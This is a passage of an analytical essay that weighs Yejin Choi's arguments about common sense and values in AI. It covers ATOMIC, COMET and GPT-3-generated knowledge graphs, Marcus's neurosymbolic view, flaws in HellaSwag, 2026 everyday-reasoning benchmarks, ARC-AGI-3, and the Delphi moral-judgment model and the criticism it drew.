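In her essay, Choi reports that the machine-written graph can exceed the human one in scale, quality and diversity. The claim about scale is plainly true, and the one about quality holds after the critic filters the statements. The claim about diversity is more doubtful. GPT-3's graph contains many more distinct statements, but they make up only 68 percent of its total before filtering and 80 percent after, compared with about 92 percent for the human graph. On how people feel after an event, GPT-3 wrote over a million statements using only about 2,000 different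 answers, while people wrote 62,000 statements using about 12,000.

The new graph was also cheap. West and colleagues put its cost at about 6,000 dollars, against a conservative 40,000 for the human-written statements.

Raters accepted 87.5 percent of the final small model's completions, compared with 73.3 percent for its teacher, GPT-3, and 81.5 percent for the same network trained on the human-written graph. Most of the gain over GPT-3 came from the critic, since the small model scored 78.4 percent without it. At least for these seven relations, people's judgments of 10,000 statements thus helped more than the 600,000 statements people had written.

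### Whether the mix was necessary

Choi presents this work as building on ATOMIC and COMET, but it undercuts her claim that COMET's generalisation would have been unattainable without combining neural networks with symbolic knowledge. GPT-3 had no special training on a commonsense graph, yet almost four in five of its unfiltered statements were acceptable. Its prompts did include examples from ATOMIC, but ten examples can't contain the knowledge needed for 165,000 events, so they mainly showed GPT-3 what kind of statement to write.

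Ordinary language models also began to pass tests of the kind Marcus had used against GPT-2. In *My Bet* (2022), Scott Alexander gave a newer version of GPT-3 nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed. It got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly the answers are marked, but nine prompts is a small sample, and the kindling prompt was not among them. The original GPT-3 still failed often. *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022), by Ernest Davis and Marcus, reports that their 157 tests of it in August 2020 produced 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. By 2026, general models were choosing explanations for ART's short stories about as accurately as people, without a dedicated graph.

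In *Will AI Ever Have Common Sense?*, a 2024 interview with Quanta Magazine, Choi raised a fair objection to such comparisons. ChatGPT's developers trained it on whatever was on the internet, where her laboratory had posted its graph, so ChatGPT is not an example of a model that learned common sense without such a graph.

The graph seems to have made little difference to general models. GPT-3 came out some months before the 2020 edition of ATOMIC, so it can't have been trained on that edition, though it may have been trained on the original. At ten or twenty tokens per statement, the whole 2020 edition would also equal less than 0.01% of the 500 billion tokens used to train GPT-3. Carefully chosen statements may matter more than their number suggests. Only a comparison of two large models that differed in nothing but the graph could settle the question, but on present evidence the graph was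 probably not necessary.

One could defend the claim by broadening the meaning of "symbolic", but the word would then no longer distinguish COMET from GPT-3. Choi's symbols are short statements in ordinary language, and developers use many human-written examples in post-training, so one might call every chatbot neuro-symbolic. By that standard, most of the web would also count as symbolic knowledge.

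### Whether curated statements make learning cheaper

There is much better evidence for a more modest claim, that well-chosen statements let a small model learn a skill that would otherwise require a very large one. The version of COMET built on BART beat GPT-3 at completing ATOMIC statements, though it had less than one four-hundredth of the parameters. Choi drew the same lesson in 2024, when she told Quanta Magazine that networks generalise quickly from written commonsense rules.

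The saving has limits, because COMET does little besides complete statements about events and objects, whereas GPT-3 could also translate or write a story. The small models also benefited from expensive earlier training. Bosselut and colleagues found that a network trained on all of ATOMIC but no ordinary text did about as well on automatic measures as one pretrained on ordinary text and then trained on a tenth of ATOMIC. West's small model depended even more on earlier training, since a much larger model had generated its training data.

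Developers now use such synthetic data, meaning training text written by models, far beyond common sense. *Prismatic Synthesis* (2025), by Jung, Han and colleagues, including Choi, applied it to mathematics and addressed the sameness that had affected GPT-3's graph. The team measured variety by comparing gradients rather than words. A small model computed a gradient for each example, which shows how training on that example would change the model's parameters. Two differently worded problems may push the parameters in the same direction, in which case the second adds little. The team grouped examples by their gradients and kept new ones that fell into groups with few examples.

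They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on data from a 32-billion-parameter one. On six of seven benchmarks, it outperformed a model that had the same starting point but had learned from DeepSeek's R1, which has 671 billion parameters. This is strong evidence that data selection can make up for a smaller teacher. It is weaker evidence that this works for common sense, because mathematical answers are easier to check than guesses about people's motives.

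In November 2026, Choi and fellow Stanford professor Carlos Guestrin launched Noeri, which has $110 million in funding and builds self-improving AI for businesses and scientists (Dina, 2026, *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI*). The company's website, *The plural of intelligence*, lists distillation and self-generated data among its research topics.

### Marcus's case for formal tools

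Marcus also calls his position neurosymbolic, but he means something else by it. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), he argues that neural networks are good at learning but weak at generalising, while classical symbolic systems generalise well but learn poorly. The symbols he has in mind are those of algorithms, equations and computer code, which apply explicit operations to explicit variables. Once trained, COMET has no such operations or variables, and it processes even the "X" in "X runs out of steam" as an ordinary token.

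Long multiplication shows the practical difference. A language model that generates the answer token by token may get a digit wrong, but if it writes a line of Python instead, the computer will multiply any two whole numbers exactly. Marcus therefore counts OpenAI's Code Interpreter, which lets a chatbot write and run programs, as neurosymbolic. He also counts AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs for the program Lean to check.

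Marcus's prime example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (2026), he describes its core as largely a big if-then conditional, with 486 branch points and up to 12 levels of nesting, inside a deterministic loop. He concludes that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling.

The first half of that conclusion is plausible. An agent that can run its own code can test whether it works, and Lean checks AlphaProof's proofs in a similar way. The second half doesn't follow, because GPT-2 would produce no useful software in the same loop. Claude Code needs both a capable model and reliable tools.

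These successes are closer to what Marcus has argued for than to anything in Choi's essay, but they do not weaken her argument about everyday reasoning. A Python interpreter can't infer why Gary dropped the matches unless a person or a language model has already supplied the information about what people do with kindling.

Formal tools can also save energy. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus reports an experiment by Timothy Duggan, Pierrick Lorang, Hong Lu and Matthias Scheutz in which a hybrid system used nearly a hundred times less energy than a purely neural system. He adds that the hybrid was purpose-built, and that he would prefer a general system that could work out what each task requires.

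## Whether scale alone would bring common sense and values

Choi's essay claims that off-the-shelf language models, which people use as released without further training for the task, fall far short of robust common sense. It also claims that "massive scale alone", meaning more parameters, text and computing power, does not give models human values. Choi makes the first claim about off-the-shelf models in general and supports the second with a test of GPT-3. In early 2022 the two claims were easy to confuse, because off-the-shelf models had mostly been trained only to predict text. ChatGPT was also available off the shelf, but OpenAI had already trained it further on human examples and ratings. Its successes are therefore evidence against the first claim, but they don't show whether scale alone would give a model human values.

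### Choi's verdict on GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4

Three weeks after ChatGPT's release, Choi said in an interview that she was a big fan of GPT-3 but that people made too much of its best answers. When someone picks out one best performance, she said, "that's actually human intelligence doing the hard work of selection" (Marchese, 2022, *An A.I. Pioneer on What We Should Really Fear*). She wanted people to look at its average performance, which she considered far from robust human intelligence.

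In her April 2023 TED talk, *Why AI Is Incredibly Smart and Shockingly Stupid*, Choi presented three mistakes by GPT-4, which OpenAI had released the month before. Asked how long 30 pieces of clothing would take to dry in the sun if five took five hours, GPT-4 answered 30 hours. Asked how to measure six litres with a 12-litre jug and a six-litre jug, it gave a four-step procedure that ended with six litres in a jug it had just emptied. Asked whether cycling over a bridge suspended over nails, screws and broken glass would cause a flat tyre, it answered that this was highly likely.

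Choi concluded that human-like common sense was still a "moonshot", and compared scaling to trying to reach the Moon by making the world's tallest building an inch taller at a time. The host, Chris Anderson, objected that recent progress had felt much faster than that. Choi then took a much more cautious position, agreeing that scale had improved performance across the board and saying nobody yet knew whether it could achieve human-like common sense. She also objected that only a few companies could afford to build and own such models, which would remain a problem even if scaling worked.

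The three questions prove little by Choi's own standard, since picking one bad answer is as selective as picking one good one. The clothes question became more informative because she kept asking it. She told Quanta Magazine in 2024 that the question became popular and ChatGPT soon got it right. When she reordered the clauses, GPT-4 failed again until someone fixed that version a month or two later. She then supposed that a shirt takes three hours to dry and a pair of trousers takes five, and ChatGPT went back to multiplying. People who know how clothes dry don't need a correction for every new wording. The pattern suggests that OpenAI had fixed particular questions rather than the underlying confusion, though Choi couldn't see what it had changed.

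In the same interview she made her largest concession, that GPT-4 had acquired "a really impressive amount of common sense" and that she had never seen anything like it in AI. She still considered it brittle, and attributed this to what people write down. Models learn that apples are edible and usually red or green because the internet mentions it, she explained, but they are less likely to learn things so trivial that hardly anyone mentions them. In April 2026 she was still lecturing on why the most advanced systems have uneven or "jagged" intelligence despite strong test scores, according to the University of Toronto's *Yejin Choi explored AI reasoning to a full house*.

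### What became of HellaSwag

Choi helped create HellaSwag (2019), one of the tests on which models now do well. It gives a model the beginning of a video description or a how-to article and four possible endings. The original GPT wrote the wrong endings, and the researchers kept those that seemed plausible to a language model but nonsensical to people. According to *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2025), they aimed for a test on which people would score about 95 percent and the best models of the time below 50 percent.

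That gap has almost closed. In their experiments, Qwen 2.5, an open model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters, chose the right ending 92 percent of the time when it saw all four endings. It was still right 70 percent of the time when they removed the beginning, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Across the models they tested, about 68 percent of choices stayed the same when they removed the beginning.

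The endings alone can reveal the right answer. Chizhov and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash check some 10,000 questions for flaws, and compared a sample of its judgments with those of human annotators. In 85 percent of the questions, it found a wildly implausible wrong ending, such as advice to choose "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl" car seats. Wrong endings contained language errors in 69 percent of the questions, compared with 24 percent for right endings. A model can therefore do well by choosing the best-written text, so a near-human score on HellaSwag is weak evidence of common sense. Rudinger's test of defeasible inference had a similar flaw, since models could often answer from the update alone.

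### Everyday questions in 2026

Choi's bridge question was still in use after GPT-4. Morrison introduces her work with it in *David, Goliath, and the future of AI*, a Stanford profile written in September 2025 or later, but reports no test of current models. A similar question that spread online in early 2026 provides better evidence: should someone who wants to wash their car walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres from home? According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), the person who first posted it tried Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and all four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home.

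Tang (2026), in *BrainBench*, collected 100 questions of this sort in 20 categories and put each to eight models several times. (The paper gives both ten runs per question and a total of 300 answers per model, which would mean three.) Repetition makes it possible to measure the average performance that Choi had asked for in 2022, and also how often a model gets a question right every time:

| Model | Correct answers | Questions correct in every run |
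|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, with extended reasoning | 80.3% | 74.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.7% | 63.0% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 39.7% | 24.0% |

The newer models did much better than GPT-4o, which also scored 39.7 percent, but they were not reliable. Questions like the one about the car wash were among the hardest, and the eight models averaged 40 percent on them. Extended reasoning raised scores by only about three points overall and lowered them in some categories.

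These figures don't show how far models trail people, because Tang had no formal human baseline and simply designed the questions to be trivial. Tang also based the 20 categories on known AI failures, so the questions test known weaknesses. Every model failed the same three questions in every run, which may mean that the models share a blind spot or that the questions are flawed.

A single model's answer can also depend heavily on the rest of the prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the car wash question. When the prompt contained only a short template for structured reasoning, the model recommended driving in all 100 trials. When the same template was inside two longer prompts written for a real product, the model recommended driving in six out of 20 trials with the first and in none with the second. With the first longer prompt, seven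 answers mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, but only two of those seven recommended driving.

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, found the same split between noticing a problem and acting on it. Each of their 1,145 items is a request for help with a plan that can't work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and includes numbers that could prompt a calculation. A model passes only if it identifies the obstacle and declines to work out the plan. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 54.8 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 passed 45.5 percent. GLM-5.1 noticed the problem but went along with the plan on 44 percent of the items, more often than it passed.

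These rates don't measure how often models fail in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues kept items that a strong model had failed and rewrote those it had passed to hide the problem better. They also marked strictly, counting an answer as a failure if it warned the user and then did the calculation.

The results still bear on Choi's explanation that models miss what people don't write down. Wu's team took cases in which a model had noticed the problem but complied, and asked it about the relevant fact without the original task. The model could often supply the fact. Simple changes to the prompt also removed much of the gap. Sonnet 4.6 must have learned that a car wash needs a car, because one template got it to 100 out of 100. In these cases the models had the knowledge but didn't use it. That fits Brachman and Levesque's view of common sense better than Choi's, because they define it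 as the ability to recall and apply the one thing that matters. Missing unwritten facts may still explain other mistakes.

### Abstraction

Choi's essay also lists new ways of learning abstraction and analogy among the unsolved problems. After her TED talk, she told Anderson that language models lacked the human ability to form hypotheses, test them by interacting with the world, and abstract concepts from the results.

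ARC-AGI-3 comes close to testing this. It consists of small interactive environments, like simple video games without instructions, in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation presented it in *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, people could solve every environment, but the leading models scored below 1 percent.

By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79 percent with the standard setup, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). His *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes ARC Prize as reporting that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent with that setup and 100 percent, which it verified, with one adapted for OpenAI's models.

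The standard scores are the ones to compare across models, because GPT-6.2 Astra got its perfect score with a test setup that people had fitted to it. By either score, models went from almost complete failure to solving most of the test in eight months, so it is no longer true that AI can't do this kind of abstraction. The scores don't show how much of the gain came from scale. Neither Tang nor Wu's team tested these two models, so their results may understate how well the best models of late 2026 handle everyday questions.

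### Delphi

Choi based her claim about values on Delphi, a model that judges everyday conduct. Her group took T5, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters, and trained it first on commonsense questions and then on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million moral judgments by crowdworkers. She calls the collection a moral textbook for machines, much as she had described ATOMIC. As with COMET, training made the model more likely to produce the judgments people gave. Delphi rates helping a friend as good and helping a friend spread fake news as bad. It rates killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong. New context can therefore overturn a moral judgment, just as it can overturn the inference that one monster is chasing another.

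The essay reports that people found 80 to 92 percent of Delphi's judgments accurate, compared with 52.3 percent for GPT-3, which had about 16 times as many parameters. Choi concludes from this that scale alone does not provide values.

In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), including Choi, published newer comparisons on Norm Bank items that Delphi had not seen in training:

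| Model | Agreement with the crowdworkers |
|---|---|
| GPT-3, no examples | 60.2% |
| GPT-3, with examples in the prompt | 82.8% |
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 79.4% |
| GPT-4, no examples | 79.5% |
| Delphi | 92.8% |

Jiang and colleagues take Delphi's lead as evidence that AI needs explicit moral textbooks, but the second row weakens that conclusion. With at most 30 examples, GPT-3's score rose by more than 22 points, passing GPT-4's score without examples. As with the commonsense graphs, the examples probably showed GPT-3 what sort of answer to give more than they taught it anything new. Delphi reached 86.9 percent after training on a thousandth of the Norm Bank, or about 1,700 judgments. The essay's low figure for GPT-3 therefore reflects unfamiliarity with the task as well as any lack of values.

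Delphi also had an advantage because its test items came from the same collection as its training data. The judgments came mainly from educated, white Americans, and a model that disagrees with them isn't necessarily wrong. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that the field concentrates on whether models match human judgments of carefully chosen scenarios. They criticise this focus because it may not be enough to assess moral reasoning in actual use.

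### The critics and Choi's reply

The Allen Institute put Delphi online in October 2021, and visitors soon got it to produce racist, sexist and pro-genocide judgments. In a milder example from Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi labeled spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as okay, but spending $15 billion as wasteful. Within days the website carried a disclaimer, and soon afterward visitors had to accept terms and conditions before asking anything.

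A more basic critique, *A Word on Machine Ethics*, appeared in November 2021, before Choi's essay was published. Its later version, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022), argues that even a perfectly accurate Delphi would be unsafe. At best, training like Delphi's yields a model that reproduces the views of the people who supplied the data. Averaging many guesses works for the weight of an ox because the ox has a true weight, but majorities can be wrong on moral questions, as they were when they approved of slavery. Societies changed their minds through argument, in which a model can't take part.

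Talat and colleagues also deny that Delphi is merely descriptive. Survey results can show that most people disapprove of something, but a program's answer of "it's wrong" prescribes a moral view to the user. Nobody is accountable for that answer, since no crowdworker gave it and the program can't be held responsible. Talat and colleagues would prefer AI that is safe the way a car with seat belts is safe, without making moral judgments.

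Choi's essay partly agrees with this. It says that AI systems "are not, and should never be, used as moral authorities", and that learning to treat people ethically doesn't give a machine authority over them. In December 2022 she told Marchese that people had mistaken Delphi for a source of moral advice. She wanted AI to learn about values so that it would not, for example, suggest dangerous activities to children or agree with Holocaust deniers. She conceded that Delphi leaned left because many of its crowdworkers did, and said AI should learn how opinions are distributed instead of enforcing a single moral framework.

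The critics were right that the website looked like an adviser despite its disclaimer, because people could type in questions and get verdicts back. But their comparison with seat belts doesn't fit chatbots well. A seat belt works the same way on every journey, whereas a chatbot has to respond differently to a novelist and a poisoner who ask similar questions. Any policy for telling them apart contains moral judgments, even if its developers never call them that.

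The 2025 paper confirms that Delphi learned prejudice from its data. Jiang's team tested it on 8,094 statements that a particular group has a particular human right, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3 percent of the statements overall, but about 6 percent of those about social class or wealth. When the team changed "have" to "should have", the overall rate fell to 0.2 percent, so some of the errors may have described the world as it is. Training on corrected answers to questions from the website roughly halved both rates.

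They also built a version that combines Delphi's judgments with ten hand-written moral principles and uses a logical solver to find the most consistent verdict. It did 3.7 percent better on hostile questions from the website and 2 percent worse on the Norm Bank. The gain is modest, but it came from adding a formal system with rules written by people, an approach the essay had treated as a dead end. Ten broad principles can evidently be a useful check on a neural network, even if they could never replace one.

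### The role of post-training

In her TED talk, Choi distinguished three kinds of training data: raw text from the web, examples that people write specially for AI, and human judgments of a model's answers. She considered raw web text inadequate alone because it contains so much racism, sexism and misinformation. The newest systems also used the other two, which she compared to textbooks and private tutors. In the tutoring step, as she described it to Quanta Magazine in 2024, a person gives an answer a thumbs up or down, and the developers adjust the network to make approved answers more likely. This step trains the model to give answers that raters want, not just to predict what people would write.

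ChatGPT is therefore not a counterexample to Choi's claim that scale alone does not provide values. If anything, the table above supports it. Agreement with the crowdworkers rose by 19 points from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5, which had received such post-training, and by a tenth of a point from GPT-3.5 to the more capable GPT-4. This isn't a controlled comparison, because OpenAI changed other things between these models and has not published the size of GPT-4. A proper test would compare one large network before and after post-training, with the same examples in the prompt.

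GPT-3's improvement with a few examples suggests that post-training makes a network favour some of what it learned in pretraining over the rest. Pretraining, in which the network predicts enormous amounts of text, teaches it a great deal about what people approve of, along with what they say when they are being cruel or dishonest. Post-training probably needs far less data, but people have to decide what the network should favour.

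According to Morrison, Choi now argues that standard post-training often narrows a model's answers towards a single view, and she and her students are looking for methods that preserve disagreement. Talat's question about accountability has also become harder to answer since Delphi. Anyone can download the Norm Bank and object to a judgment in it, but the companies behind the most widely used chatbots keep most of their post-training data private.
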